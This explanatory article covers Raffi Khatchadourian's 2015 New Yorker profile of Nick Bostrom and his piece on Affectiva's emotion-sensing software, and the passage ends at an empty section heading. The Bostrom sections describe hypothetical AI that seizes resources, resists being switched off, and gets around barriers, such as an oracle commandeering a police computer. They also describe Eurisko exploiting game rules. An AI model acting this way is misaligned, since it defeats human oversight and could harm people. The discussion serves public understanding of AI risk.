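# Raffi Khatchadourian's "The Doomsday Invention" and early press coverage of Nick Bostrom

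## Raffi Khatchadourian and his two 2015 articles on AI

"The Doomsday Invention" is a long article by the American journalist Raffi Khatchadourian about the future of artificial intelligence and the fear that it could destroy humanity. The New Yorker published it on November 23, 2015, on pages 64 to 79, under "A Reporter at Large," its heading for extended reporting. The article was part of the annual Tech Issue and carried the magazine's first interactive illustration, according to the page *The New Yorker* by HunterGatherer, which designed the artwork.

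The article profiles Nick Bostrom, a Swedish-born philosopher at Oxford. In 2005 he founded the university's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which he directed until it closed in 2024. His book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014. A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every field. One imagined route to it is the British mathematician I. J. Good's idea of an intelligence explosion, in which a machine able to design better machines would set off rapid, repeated self-improvement. Bostrom counts this among the existential risks, which could end humanity or permanently destroy its potential. *Barbied Wire*, a NextDraft newsletter item from November 2015, highlighted the article's one-sentence summary of his thesis that true AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons and that careless development could end in human extinction.

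### Khatchadourian's career

Khatchadourian, a native of Long Island with a master's degree in international relations from Columbia University, began his journalism career in Moscow. He was chief copy editor of The Russia Journal, an English-language weekly there, and wrote news and editorials for it. In 2001 he traveled in Uzbekistan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan to report on American military involvement in Afghanistan. In 2003 The Village Voice ran his five-part series on an oil pipeline from Azerbaijan to Turkey, and he joined The New Yorker as a fact-checker. His first article for the magazine, "Azzam the American," appeared in January 2007, and he became a staff writer in 2008.

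"Azzam the American" is about Adam Gadahn, an Oregon-born propagandist for Al-Qaeda. Khatchadourian never spoke to him, and worked from Gadahn's essays, videos and audio recordings, and from interviews with terrorism experts and people who knew the family. For later articles, he combined archival research with long access to a central figure. For "No Secrets" (2010), he spent time in Iceland with Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks, while Assange's team prepared a leaked video of American airstrikes in Baghdad. "Operation Delirium" (2012) draws on Colonel James Ketchum, who had helped run Cold War experiments in which the US Army gave soldiers mind-altering chemicals, often without telling them what the chemicals were. Ketchum defended the work to Khatchadourian but struggled with his own conscience.

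Khatchadourian's earlier article most like "The Doomsday Invention" is "A Star in a Bottle" (2014), about the international effort to build ITER, a fusion reactor in the south of France. Both articles explain difficult science to general readers, and both describe an unfinished machine whose promoters hoped it would change the fate of the planet.

Khatchadourian came to AI as a generalist and has since written about other subjects. Longform's *Raffi Khatchadourian*, an index of his articles up to November 2021, includes the collapse of a cybersecurity firm, the danger from space junk, and the mass detention of Uyghurs and Kazakhs in Xinjiang. "The Doomsday Invention" is its only entry on AI. The index is incomplete, since it omits his other 2015 article on AI, but no article by him on AI after 2015 has turned up elsewhere either.

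The sources identify the work behind only some of Khatchadourian's honors, and none of it is his 2015 writing on AI. Safina Center's *Raffi Khatchadourian*, a biographical page from a conservation group that gave him a fellowship to study whaling, lists him as a three-time National Magazine Award finalist, twice for profiles and once for multimedia, and as the recipient of a Robert F. Kennedy Journalism Award in 2022. EVN Report's *Raffi Khatchadourian* lists only two of the three nominations but names the nominated work, "Azzam the American" and "Secrets of Edgewood," the multimedia companion to his reporting on the Army experiments.

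### "We Know How You Feel"

On January 19, 2015, ten months before the Bostrom profile, The New Yorker published Khatchadourian's "We Know How You Feel." The article focuses on Rana el Kaliouby, an Egyptian computer scientist. In 2009, el Kaliouby and Rosalind Picard, a professor at the MIT Media Lab, founded the company Affectiva near Boston. Picard had pioneered affective computing, which involves building machines that detect and respond to human emotion. Affectiva's signature product was Affdex, a program that analyzes facial expressions through an ordinary webcam.

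Affdex depends on the work of the psychologist Paul Ekman, who began trying in the 1960s to describe emotions as geometrical patterns on the face. Physics Today's *Computers learning to read human facial expressions* (2015), a notice of Khatchadourian's article, explains that these patterns relate moving points, such as the eyebrows and the corners of the lips, to fixed points, such as the nose. Ekman's work led to the Facial Action Coding System, a catalog of small facial muscle movements, each a numbered "action unit." In unit 4 the brow furrows, and in unit 12 the corners of the lips rise. The standard catalog has 46 action units, and Affectiva's program sampled about 15 of them at any time, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Smile, Frown, Grimace and Grin* (2015).

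Khatchadourian's account of the software follows the same division. *Metadata, and How You Feel* (Kift, 2015) quotes and paraphrases passages in which Affdex first calculates the proportions between the fixed features. The software then scans the skin for changes of texture, such as wrinkles around an eye, and combines these with the movable points to model the face as it reacts. Finally, it compares that model with the many expressions it has already processed.

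Affectiva's engineers published the details a year later in *AFFDEX SDK* (McDuff, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2016). The program first finds each face in the picture and places 34 landmarks on it, discarding the face if it cannot place them with enough confidence. It then converts the region inside the landmarks into numbers that record the direction and strength of the edges in each small patch. This captures skin texture, because wrinkles are edges. Classifiers trained on tens of thousands of hand-coded images then score each facial action from 0 (absent) to 100 (present). Emotions come in only at the last step, when the program combines the action scores into seven further scores, for anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness, surprise and contempt. It does this using a table by Ekman and his colleague Wallace Friesen that links facial movements with emotions.

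The newer version works on the same plan with different machinery. Smart Eye, the Swedish company that bought Affectiva in 2021, replaced most of the hand-designed steps with deep learning, the method of training many-layered neural networks on large numbers of examples. Bishay, Preston and colleagues (2022), in *AFFDEX 2.0*, report that the networks use just four landmarks (the outer corners of the eyes, the tip of the nose and the chin) and detect 20 facial actions. The emotion score is still simple arithmetic:

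emotion score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₂₀a₂₀ (then normalized)

Each *a* is the score for one facial action, and each *w* is a weight derived from the same Ekman–Friesen table. For anger, a furrowed brow, lowered lip corners and pressed lips have positive weights. Raised brows and a smile have negative weights, which reduces false alarms.

### From autism research to advertising

El Kaliouby originally wanted to help autistic children who have trouble reading faces, not to serve advertisers. She became interested in these children at the University of Cambridge and proposed what she called an "emotional hearing aid." The National Science Foundation first refused a grant because the project seemed too difficult, but she and her colleagues still built a prototype, a pair of glasses with a tiny camera, blinking lights and a headphone. The wearer might hear a prompt such as "This person is bored."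 A second application succeeded, and her MIT team spent three years developing the device and testing it at a school in Rhode Island. Smithsonian magazine reports that the children's experiences were overwhelmingly positive.

The grant ended in 2008, when companies were showing interest. At the urging of Frank Moss, then the Media Lab's director, el Kaliouby and Picard dropped the glasses and turned the software into an online service. By July 2014, MIT News reported, Affectiva had raised more than $20 million, and its clients included Kellogg and Unilever. In a study for Mars, about 1,500 people in the United States and Europe watched more than 200 advertisements, and Affectiva used their reactions and a survey to help predict short-term sales. El Kaliouby said the aim was "to become the emotion layer of the Internet."

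Khatchadourian found Affdex in use at a CBS laboratory in Las Vegas that tests new shows. He also reported that, during the 2012 presidential election, el Kaliouby's team showed over two hundred viewers excerpts from the debates between Barack Obama and Mitt Romney and used the software to track their faces. According to the team, the program could tell which candidate a viewer favored 73 percent of the time. That is better than the 50 percent expected from guessing, but still wrong more than a quarter of the time.

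Much of the unease in the article came from Affectiva's own founders. Picard told Khatchadourian that businesses had asked the company to spy on their employees without their knowledge, and that it had refused. "But it's tough when you are a little startup," she added, and someone is offering money. She eventually left as the company's focus moved from medicine to business. El Kaliouby could imagine that playing a YouTube video would one day switch on the laptop's camera and record the viewer's reactions. Another possibility was a videoconferencing tool that would alert one party when the other had smirked and so was probably unpersuaded.

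Few laws covered any of this. In 2013 Mike Capuano, a congressman from Massachusetts, drafted the We Are Watching You Act, which would have required companies to announce when such sensing began and let people turn it off. Industry lobbied against the bill, and Capuano could not find enough support for it. Kift, writing for a privacy research group at New York University, also noted that American law gives weak protection to metadata and to information that people voluntarily give a company. If courts treated facial reactions as either one, the government could subpoena them from a firm like Affectiva, even if the firm had refused every official who asked for its technology.

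### Whether a face reveals a feeling

These worries all assume that the software works, which critics have since attacked more than anything else about the technology. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues made the fullest case in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), a review of the research on facial movements and emotion. They asked how reliably an emotion produces its supposed expression, whether that expression is specific to the emotion, and whether the link generalizes across situations and cultures. They found that people scowl in anger and smile in happiness more often than chance would predict. But expressions vary widely, even among people in the same situation, and the same facial configuration can accompany several emotions, so they concluded that nobody can confidently infer anger from a scowl.

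Newer research has not settled the question. In 2021 Juan Durán and José-Miguel Fernández-Dols pooled studies that had measured both emotion and expression, and found that the predicted expression accompanied the emotion in only a minority of cases. The same year Alan Cowen and colleagues reported in Nature that, in six million videos from 144 countries, sixteen kinds of facial expression tended to occur in similar social contexts around the world. These results are compatible, because an expression can be associated with a type of occasion across millions of videos and still be a poor guide to what one person feels at one moment.

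Affectiva's own material shows the specificity problem. Daniel McDuff, then its director of research, told Smithsonian magazine that unit 1, the raised inner brow, marks fear. Some of the company's partners used the same movement to measure sentimentality. Others used the furrowed brow, which is part of the formula for anger, to measure confusion. When Bishay and colleagues tested the furrowed brow alone, it scored 53 to 58 at separating confusing advertisements from clear ones, depending on the software version, where 50 is chance. A model using six combinations of movements scored 86. Their model of sentimentality scored 79 at telling sentimental advertisements from others, but only 60 at picking out the sentimental moments within them.

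The strongest defense of Affdex is the narrow one that it detects expressions, and whether expressions reveal emotions is a question for psychologists. In MetaFilter's discussion of the article that January, *Runs smiling face infinitely looped* (2015), a reader argued that the program does its job if it agrees with expert coders about which muscles moved, and that any further error is a fault in Ekman's theory. The software does well on that test. The 2022 version averaged 0.88 across the facial actions, up from 0.84, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, although its score was only 0.71 for people over 65. But Affectiva sold "emotion sensing," so its customers were paying for the inference from expressions to emotions, which this defense doesn't cover.

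El Kaliouby has conceded some of this. She has compared the technology to a toddler that can register basic emotions but has much to learn, according to Computer History Museum's *How Affectiva’s Rana el Kaliouby Is Engineering Emotional Intelligence*, and she planned to add gestures and tone of voice. More signals should help, but they answer Barrett's objection only if someone checks them against what people actually feel. In response to concerns about misuse, she said in Should This Exist?'s *Software that detects how you feel* that "any technology in human history is neutral" and that what matters is how people decide to use it.

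The scientific objection also matters more for some uses of the technology than for others. An advertiser who averages the reactions of 1,500 viewers can tolerate large errors about each of them, but an employer judging one applicant cannot. European law now makes a similar distinction. Since February 2, 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that infer emotions from faces, voices or other biometric data in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. Its preamble cites limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalizability, the same three objections Barrett raised. The European Commission's guidelines extend the workplace ban to job applicants. That would rule out one use Smithsonian magazine suggested for Affectiva's service in 2015, in which an airline screens video applications for flight attendants with convincing smiles. European schools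 probably couldn't use the software Affectiva piloted for online courses either, which was meant to show when a student was bored or frustrated.

Outside work and education, the Act treats emotion recognition as high-risk but legal, so advertising research can continue. Anyone using the technology must inform the people exposed to it, which is half of what Capuano had wanted. In 2026 the research-software company iMotions was still selling its *Affectiva SDK* for testing advertisements and monitoring drivers.

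### A product and a prediction

When Khatchadourian wrote about Affdex, customers were already paying for it. He could watch it run and interview its inventors, and a skeptic could compare its output with the judgment of trained coders or with chocolate sales. His November article was about superintelligence, which did not exist and could not be tested, so he had to rely on Bostrom's reasoning and on what AI researchers thought of it. The second article's premise was not obvious to every reader of the first. "AI remains as far away as ever," another commenter had written at MetaFilter in January, dismissing Affdex as mere image processing.

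## How "The Doomsday Invention" presents Bostrom and his argument

Khatchadourian's *The Doomsday Invention* (2015) has three numbered parts. He had no superintelligence to observe, so he began with Bostrom, who worries about one. "Omens" opens with a summary of Bostrom's thesis about AI, then turns to his life, his institute and his views on the far future. "The Machines" goes back to the 1955 proposal for a summer project at Dartmouth that started AI as a field, then sets out the argument of *Superintelligence*. "Mission Control" returns to Oxford, then moves to a Royal Society conference in London, where Bostrom meets people building AI.

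"The Doomsday Invention" therefore presents AI as one case of a broader view that technology keeps advancing and some advance may prove fatal. The AI argument doesn't depend on that view, since someone with no opinion about aliens or the next billion years could still worry that engineers will build a machine they can't control.

### The far future and the Great Filter

Bostrom thinks the distant future may be easier to predict than the near future. He once argued that nobody knows where a traveler will be an hour into her journey, but after five hours she will be at her destination. Similarly, if history started over, the industrial revolution might come at another time or place, but after a hundred thousand years people would probably have all the same inventions. His Technological Completion Conjecture is that people will eventually gain every important basic capability that some possible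 technology could provide, unless scientific and technological work effectively stops.

Khatchadourian sorts the futures Bostrom considers into three kinds. Humanity may become "posthuman," overcoming death and colonizing the universe. It may go extinct or suffer a disaster from which it never recovers. Or life may go on much as it does now, as in "Star Trek," where Captain Kirk can land in Depression-era Manhattan and blend in. The conjecture makes the third outcome less likely the further ahead one looks. But it sets no dates and is compatible with thousands of years of ordinary life, so it can't show by itself that anyone alive today should worry.

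Bostrom then treats extinction as a nearly infinite loss, so even a tiny reduction in its probability has nearly infinite value. He takes little comfort from humanity's survival so far, because nobody could survive an extinction to record how often it happens, and because people in the seventeenth century lacked the technology to cause one.

"The Doomsday Invention" then presents Bostrom's argument that life on Mars would be bad news. Our galaxy has about ten billion Earth-like planets, many of them far older than Earth. One, Kepler 452b, may have a head start of 1.5 billion years. Bostrom estimates that probes traveling at one percent of the speed of light could colonize the Milky Way in 20 million years, a seventy-fifth of that head start. Yet nobody has seen any sign of an alien civilization. Some step between dead matter and a civilization that spreads through space must stop almost everything,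 and Bostrom calls this step a Great Filter.

If the filter was the origin of life, humanity has already passed it. A microbe that had evolved independently on Mars would suggest that life starts easily, so the filter probably comes later and might still lie ahead. A fossil vertebrate would be worse, because it would rule out more early steps. "Dead rocks and lifeless sands would lift my spirits," Bostrom wrote. A filter still ahead would have to stop nearly every civilization. Asteroids and volcanoes would spare some, so he suspects a technology that almost every advanced civilization discovers and almost none survives.

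AI is a poor candidate for that technology, though readers will naturally assume it is the one meant, because "Omens" ends there and "The Machines" begins with the birth of AI. A superintelligence that destroyed its makers while gathering resources would have good reason to keep expanding, and astronomers should be able to see what it built as easily as what living aliens built. Khatchadourian doesn't mention that the Great Filter, though a reason to worry about technological extinction in general, gives little support to the specific fear in the rest of the article.

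### From sparrows to superintelligence

Khatchadourian retells the fable that opens *Superintelligence*. Some sparrows decide to raise an owl to protect and advise them. Finding an owl egg looks so hard that they put off learning how to tame an owl until they have one. Bostrom leaves the fable unfinished. He worries that solving the control problem, which means making a superintelligent machine do what people want, will take longer than building the machine.

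Khatchadourian's main example of a machine with unexpected methods is Eurisko, a program from 1981 that taught itself a naval role-playing game. After ten thousand matches, it settled on a fleet of thousands of small, immobile ships, most of them cannon fodder, and decisively beat its human opponents in a national tournament. They insisted on new rules, but Eurisko won again the next year by making its damaged ships sink themselves.

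Bostrom asks what such a program would do if it had broad intelligence and access to the internet. His answer depends on instrumental goals, which are useful to pursue whatever the final goal is. A machine whose only goal is to win a game is more likely to win if it has more resources and better technology, and if nobody can switch it off. It could harm people without hating them, by disregarding them as people disregard ants.

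This reasoning works only if a machine can become very intelligent without acquiring human feelings or ethics, and if it will hold rigidly to its original goal. Khatchadourian reports that Bostrom believes these premises but gives almost none of Bostrom's reasons, though a skeptic would probably attack both first.

An obvious safeguard is to build an oracle, a machine that pursues no goals and only answers yes or no. Bostrom isn't sure that would be safer, because "there might be agent-like processes within it." Khatchadourian illustrates this with an oracle that is asked whether someone could convert a DeLorean into a time machine and travel to 1955, as in "Back to the Future." The oracle might start testing hypotheses and end up using a police computer to impound a real DeLorean near a clock tower. The example is a joke, but answering a hard question is still a task, and extra resources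 help with it. A cautious designer would keep the oracle away from police computers, but Bostrom replies that a superintelligence could get around any such barrier. Khatchadourian loses patience here, writing that Bostrom "often ascribes nearly divine abilities to machines."

The last step in Bostrom's argument is that superintelligence could come as a surprise, because progress could look slow until a machine was one step away from it. He imagines researchers working for decades to match the intelligence of a mouse, then a chimp, then the "village idiot." The brains of the village idiot and the scientific genius are almost identical, he says, so engineers might find the remaining gap easy to close. This route doesn't require an intelligence explosion, but it assumes that what separates two human brains is also easy to add to a machine. Even then, a machine as clever as a human genius isn't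 yet a superintelligence. The researchers Khatchadourian interviewed disagreed mainly about how soon any of this might happen.

Khatchadourian mentions the "primary founder" of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a former Extropian who wrote a great deal about the dangers of AI, but doesn't name him. He is Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer who often corresponded with Bostrom and later wrote a paper with him, according to *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (Ough, 2025), a book about people who try to prevent global disasters. The omission makes Bostrom look more solitary than he was, although Khatchadourian does say that Bostrom's contribution was to bring rigor to other people's "messy corpus of ideas."

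The article also omits Bostrom's paperclip example. His *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) introduced it, describing a machine that makes paperclips until it has turned first the Earth and then parts of space into factories. Eurisko, a real program, serves some of the same purpose in the article. But it only sank ships in a game, so it doesn't show how a harmless-sounding goal could kill everyone, as the paperclip example does.

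### The expected-value sum

Khatchadourian uses a calculation to show what Bostrom thinks is at stake. If there is even a one percent chance of a future with "trillions of digital minds," then reducing an existential threat by a billionth of a billionth of one percent would supposedly be worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion present-day lives.

The chance of that future is 10⁻², the reduction in risk is 10⁻²⁰, and the claimed result is 10¹¹ × 10⁹, or 10²⁰ lives. If *N* is the number of future lives at stake:

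10⁻² × 10⁻²⁰ × N = 10²⁰, so N = 10⁴²

If only a trillion (10¹²) minds were at stake, the expected gain would be one ten-billionth of a single life, and the argument would fail.

The original calculation is in Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). He starts with a cautious case in which a billion people live on Earth for a billion years, which makes 10¹⁶ lives of about a century each. Reducing the risk by a millionth of a percentage point (10⁻⁸) would then save an expected 100 million (10⁸) lives. Next he considers simulated brains running on computers throughout the reachable universe, which gives 10⁵² lives. Khatchadourian's version comes from this second case, but Bostrom's printed answer is also wrong, as the table shows.

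| Future lives at stake | Where the figure comes from | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹² | One trillion, on the scale of Khatchadourian's "trillions" | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 10⁴² | The number needed for the stated result | 10²⁰ |
| 10⁵² | Bostrom's 2013 estimate | 10³⁰ |

Bostrom understated his own result by a factor of ten billion, which does not weaken his conclusion. Khatchadourian kept the understated result but replaced the huge number Bostrom calculated it from with one far too small to produce it. He also dropped some of Bostrom's hedges. He says Bostrom believes his work "could dwarf the moral importance of anything else," whereas Bostrom writes that "one might consequently argue" for such a priority. Bostrom also assumes for simplicity that the value of lives adds up regardless of when people live, and he calls the resulting principle a rule of thumb at best.

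Such sums may be a poor guide to action even if the arithmetic is correct. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, grants that future lives count fully but objects to the treatment of risk. Even the cautious figure of 10¹⁶ lives requires humanity to survive for ten million centuries. If the risk of extinction in each century is *r*, the chance of surviving that long is (1 − r)¹⁰,⁰⁰⁰,⁰⁰⁰. For this chance to reach even one in a hundred million, *r* must stay below about two in a million. Many people who study these risks put the risk for this century at 15 to 20 percent. Bostrom's "tiny" reduction is therefore enormous, and most of it must happen in future centuries, which nobody alive today controls.

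Suppose instead that people can change only the risk in their own century, and that every later century carries a 20 percent risk. Humanity can then expect about four more centuries (0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + … = 4). Removing this century's risk completely would raise that to five, a gain that is well worth having but far smaller than ten million centuries.

The usual reply is the "Time of Perils" hypothesis, that existential risk is high now but will soon fall to a permanently low level. If so, surviving the present danger secures most of the long future, and the expected value of reducing the risk is again huge. Bostrom's expectation that humanity will either transcend its limits or perish roughly fits this hypothesis. But the calculation then depends on a forecast of lasting safety, and multiplying by 10⁵² does not support that forecast. The case for taking AI risk seriously does not need this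 calculation, because anyone who sees a five percent chance that AI will kill everyone now alive has enough reason to act without counting digital minds.

### The portrait

Khatchadourian describes Bostrom as a "reinvented man." As a bored Swedish teenager in 1989, Bostrom came across an anthology of German philosophy in a library, read it in a forest clearing and decided that he had wasted his life. He finished his last year of school at home, passing the exams in ten weeks. In 1996, as a graduate student in London, he joined the email list of the Extropians, who hoped that technology would end disease and even death. A year later he co-founded the World Transhumanist Association, which was less libertarian and more academic than the Extropians.

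By 2015 Bostrom was blending his lunch into a drink to save time. Khatchadourian went shopping with him and watched him make what he called his "elixir" from lettuce, carrots, cauliflower, broccoli, blueberries, turmeric, vanilla, oat milk and whey powder. Bostrom avoided handshakes, chewed nicotine gum in case it helped him think, and kept fourteen lamps in his office. He wore a leather ankle band with contact details for Alcor, a cryonics facility in Arizona that will store his body in liquid nitrogen in the hope that someone can later revive him or upload his mind.

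Daniel Hill, a philosopher who knew Bostrom as a student, told Khatchadourian that Bostrom's interest in science grew from an "understandable desire to live forever." That desire may explain why Bostrom thinks so much about uploaded minds and the next billion years, but it's a poor explanation for his warnings. Someone who hopes AI will save him from death has a motive to play down its dangers, but Bostrom emphasized them.

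Two rooms at FHI are named after the Soviet officers Vasili Arkhipov and Stanislav Petrov. During the Cuban missile crisis, Arkhipov dissuaded his submarine's captain from a nuclear strike. Khatchadourian thinks the names hint that the staff saw themselves as obscure technical people who might save the world while most others disagreed with them. Arkhipov's story also supports Bostrom's point about history, since a world that survived because one man objected wasn't very safe.

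Bostrom hesitated before letting Khatchadourian watch a discussion in the Petrov Room, hinting that some ideas might be dangerous to spread. About half a dozen staff members discussed whether a disaster such as a continent-wide famine could set off political events that ended in extinction. If it could, a merely catastrophic risk might deserve as much attention as an existential one. This is a serious problem for Bostrom's argument, because his calculations depend on valuing the two very differently. Khatchadourian describes Bostrom's gray hoodie and his pleasure at the whiteboard but does not report what the group concluded.

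Other details mostly make Bostrom seem odd, sometimes odder than the facts warrant. Khatchadourian calls Bostrom's late working hours "idiosyncratic" and separately describes his marriage to a woman in Montreal as "largely mediated by technology." Ough, who also visited FHI in 2015, writes that Bostrom worked at night partly to stay in touch with his wife and young son across the Atlantic.

### Lanier's charge of religion

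Jaron Lanier, a Microsoft researcher and writer on technology, gave Khatchadourian a reason to discount the whole subject. "This is not an honest conversation," he said. People think it is about technology, he argued, "but it is really about religion," and they dramatize their beliefs with a story about the end of days.

Khatchadourian doesn't endorse the charge, but his vocabulary often fits it. He describes Bostrom as a "sage" to Silicon Valley who wants to become a "seer," finds moments of "messianic urgency" in Bostrom's book, and likens the machines Bostrom imagines to "a digital god." The article ends with a walk through a London park, during which Bostrom himself compares the merging of digital minds to religious ideas of heaven. But Khatchadourian admires the "precisely calibrated mechanics" of Bostrom's arguments and describes how attentively Bostrom listens to objections.

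Bostrom knew he risked looking foolish. "Traditionally, this topic domain has been occupied by cranks," he said, and he thought serious academics stayed away for fear of being associated with them. At least one of Khatchadourian's criticisms is unfair to Bostrom. Khatchadourian quotes the book's question about a future AI with an IQ of 6,455, "then what?", as proof that parts of the book are too extravagant to take seriously. In the book, Bostrom asks this to make the skeptical point that nobody could tell from such a score what the machine could do.

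Lanier's charge is about motives and does not address the premises of the control problem. The worry also predates the movement he has in mind. Khatchadourian reports that Alan Turing said in 1951, decades before the Extropians, that people should expect machines to take control. The charge has more force against the expected-value calculation, which resembles Pascal's wager because it lets a tiny chance of an enormous reward outweigh everything else. Bostrom recognizes that difficulty, and wrote a dialogue in which a mugger uses similar reasoning on Pascal.

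O'Sullivan (2025) makes a more political version of the complaint in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, criticizing technology's "prophets" for presenting God-like AI as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can make it safe. The criticism fits the heads of AI companies better than it fits Bostrom in 2015, when he was raising money for a small research institute.

### The 1996 email and the end of FHI

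Khatchadourian called the Extropians' discussions "nerdy, lunatic, imaginative, thought-provoking." His article does not mention a message Bostrom sent them in 1996, during a conversation about offensive ways of speaking. Bostrom wrote that black people "are more stupid than whites," and that he liked the sentence and thought it was true. He added that most people would hear it as hatred, and used a racial slur to express what they would hear, as Oxford's student newspaper Cherwell reported.

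Émile P. Torres, a former supporter of Bostrom's ideas who had become a critic, found the email, and Bostrom published it himself on January 9, 2023. In *Apology for an Old Email*, he calls it "disgusting" and says he apologized within 24 hours of sending it. He blames unequal education, nutrition and health care for differences in social outcomes. On whether genes also contribute to differences between groups in cognitive ability, he says only that it isn't his area of expertise. One reader in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Nick Bostrom's Apology for an Old Email* called that passage a "dog-whistle" and thought Bostrom was mainly trying to limit the damage. Oxford suspended and investigated him. In August 2023 it told him that it did not consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere.

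The email changes how Khatchadourian's portrait of Bostrom reads, though it has no bearing on whether the control problem is real. In it, Bostrom said that the more repugnant a correct statement sounded, the more it appealed to him. Khatchadourian shows the attractive side of that taste for startling conclusions through Bostrom's fables and his hope that Mars is lifeless.

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) closed on April 16, 2024. In its closing statement, it blamed "administrative headwinds" in Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which froze its hiring and fundraising from 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. Anders Sandberg, a senior researcher at FHI, wrote of "gradual suffocation by faculty bureaucracy," the Oxford Times reported. Oxford said only that it regularly reviews how best to organize its research. Bostrom told Ough that the university had privately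 said it lacked the capacity to manage FHI and had denied that the email played a part. The email can't have started FHI's trouble, since the freeze began more than two years before the email became public, but it may have made a rescue harder.

Former colleagues put some of the blame on FHI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former senior staff member, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative." When Owen Cotton-Barratt resigned in 2021, he criticized Bostrom for delegating badly and putting his own research ahead of relations with the university. Khatchadourian had noticed some of this in 2015, reporting that Bostrom could be stubborn about the position of an office plant and had designed the institute's logo himself.

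### Bostrom's views in 2025 and 2026

Bostrom now thinks superintelligence is close. He told the London Standard in 2025, "It's all happening now" (quoted in Al-Sibai, 2025, *The Man Who Proposed Simulation Theory Has a Dire Warning*). On his website in 2026, he calls its arrival "presumably not very far off." He also denies being a "gung-ho transhumanist" or a "consequentialist fanatic" who would back any policy said to reduce existential risk.

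In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues for taking the risk of developing superintelligence, which he compares to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. He considers only the interests of people already alive, all of whom will die if nothing changes. Suppose, for example, that someone has 40 years left to live, and that success would give them 1,000 years while failure would kill them immediately. The gamble raises their life expectancy as long as the chance of failure is below 96 percent.

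Bostrom's models are more elaborate, but he too finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. Under many assumptions, he recommends moving quickly to the necessary capability and then pausing briefly before full deployment. His slogan is "swift to harbor, slow to berth," quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026). Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares argue that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone will die. Bostrom replies that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies" (quoted in Clark, *Import AI 445*, 2026).

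The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström once wrote that *Superintelligence* might prove the most important alarm bell since "Silent Spring," but in *Full speed ahead* he calls the acceleration he sees in Bostrom's 2026 paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, "abhorrent." Bostrom told Ough in 2024 that there had been "no fundamental shift" in his thinking, and his 2013 and 2026 papers can be consistent because they count different people. The 2013 paper placed nearly all the value in future lives, which made a long delay worth accepting for safety, while the 2026 paper counts only existing people, who would lose their only chance of a much longer life through delay. In a note to the online version of the 2026 paper, Bostrom says he had planned to analyze timing from the impersonal point of view as well, but left that for future work "which might never get done."

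## What the article reported from AI researchers, and how it has held up

Bostrom's warning is urgent only if superintelligence could arrive fairly soon, and Khatchadourian asked people who build AI whether it could. He interviewed nine of them: Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, David McAllester of the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, Bart Selman of Cornell, Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford, Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, Tomaso Poggio of MIT, Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon and Geoffrey Hinton of Google. He also interviewed Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with existential risk.

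Khatchadourian writes that the people who see no problem "tend to work in artificial intelligence," but his own interviews are more mixed. Feigenbaum and Etzioni dismissed the danger as remote, and Poggio doubted that the newest systems understood anything. Russell and McAllester took it seriously. Horvitz wanted someone to look into it even if the odds were low. The article also quotes Andrew Ng, then at the Chinese company Baidu, identifying him only as a "leading researcher" who worried about AI no more than about overpopulation on Mars.

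Khatchadourian visited FHI and attended a Royal Society meeting, but he had to rely on participants and documents for the two conferences central to his account of a change of mood among researchers.

### From Asilomar to Puerto Rico

Horvitz set up the first meeting when he was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main professional body. His panel met at Asilomar, in California, at the end of February 2009. Khatchadourian reports that most panelists were skeptical of an intelligence explosion and wanted more technical work done before anyone evaluated the dangers.

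The panel was more dismissive than Khatchadourian's summary suggests. *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) also reports skepticism about any "large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems." The group that studied the question suggested telling the public about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and explaining why scientists felt comfortable. Khatchadourian's summary leaves out this advice, though Selman conveyed a similar attitude to him: "it's all academic—it's not going to happen."

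Tegmark's institute held the second meeting in San Juan from January 2 to 5, 2015, just under six years after the first, though Khatchadourian gives the gap as seven. The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists Bostrom, Selman, Elon Musk and the Skype founder Jaan Tallinn as speakers at the session "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" The organizers admitted no journalists. Afterward many prominent researchers signed an open letter calling for work to keep AI "robust and beneficial."

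A different guest list could explain some of the change. Bostrom, several of his FHI colleagues, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares attended the Puerto Rico meeting, and none of them had sat on Horvitz's panel. But Mitchell, Selman, Margaret Boden, Tom Dietterich and David Parkes, who are among the panelists named in AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures*, also went to Puerto Rico.

Selman's slides are better evidence of a real shift than the letter, which a skeptic could have signed. In *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman told the conference that sentiment had changed "among a good fraction of AI researchers," mainly because machines were starting to see and hear. Researchers had spent decades on planning and reasoning methods that assumed something else would supply perception. Stanley, a self-driving car from 2005, still drove "blind," in Selman's words. With working perception,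 engineers could use the older methods. Selman added that researchers had reached no consensus about what to do.

The unease has since spread. In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in one survey favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems.

### Who paid for the research

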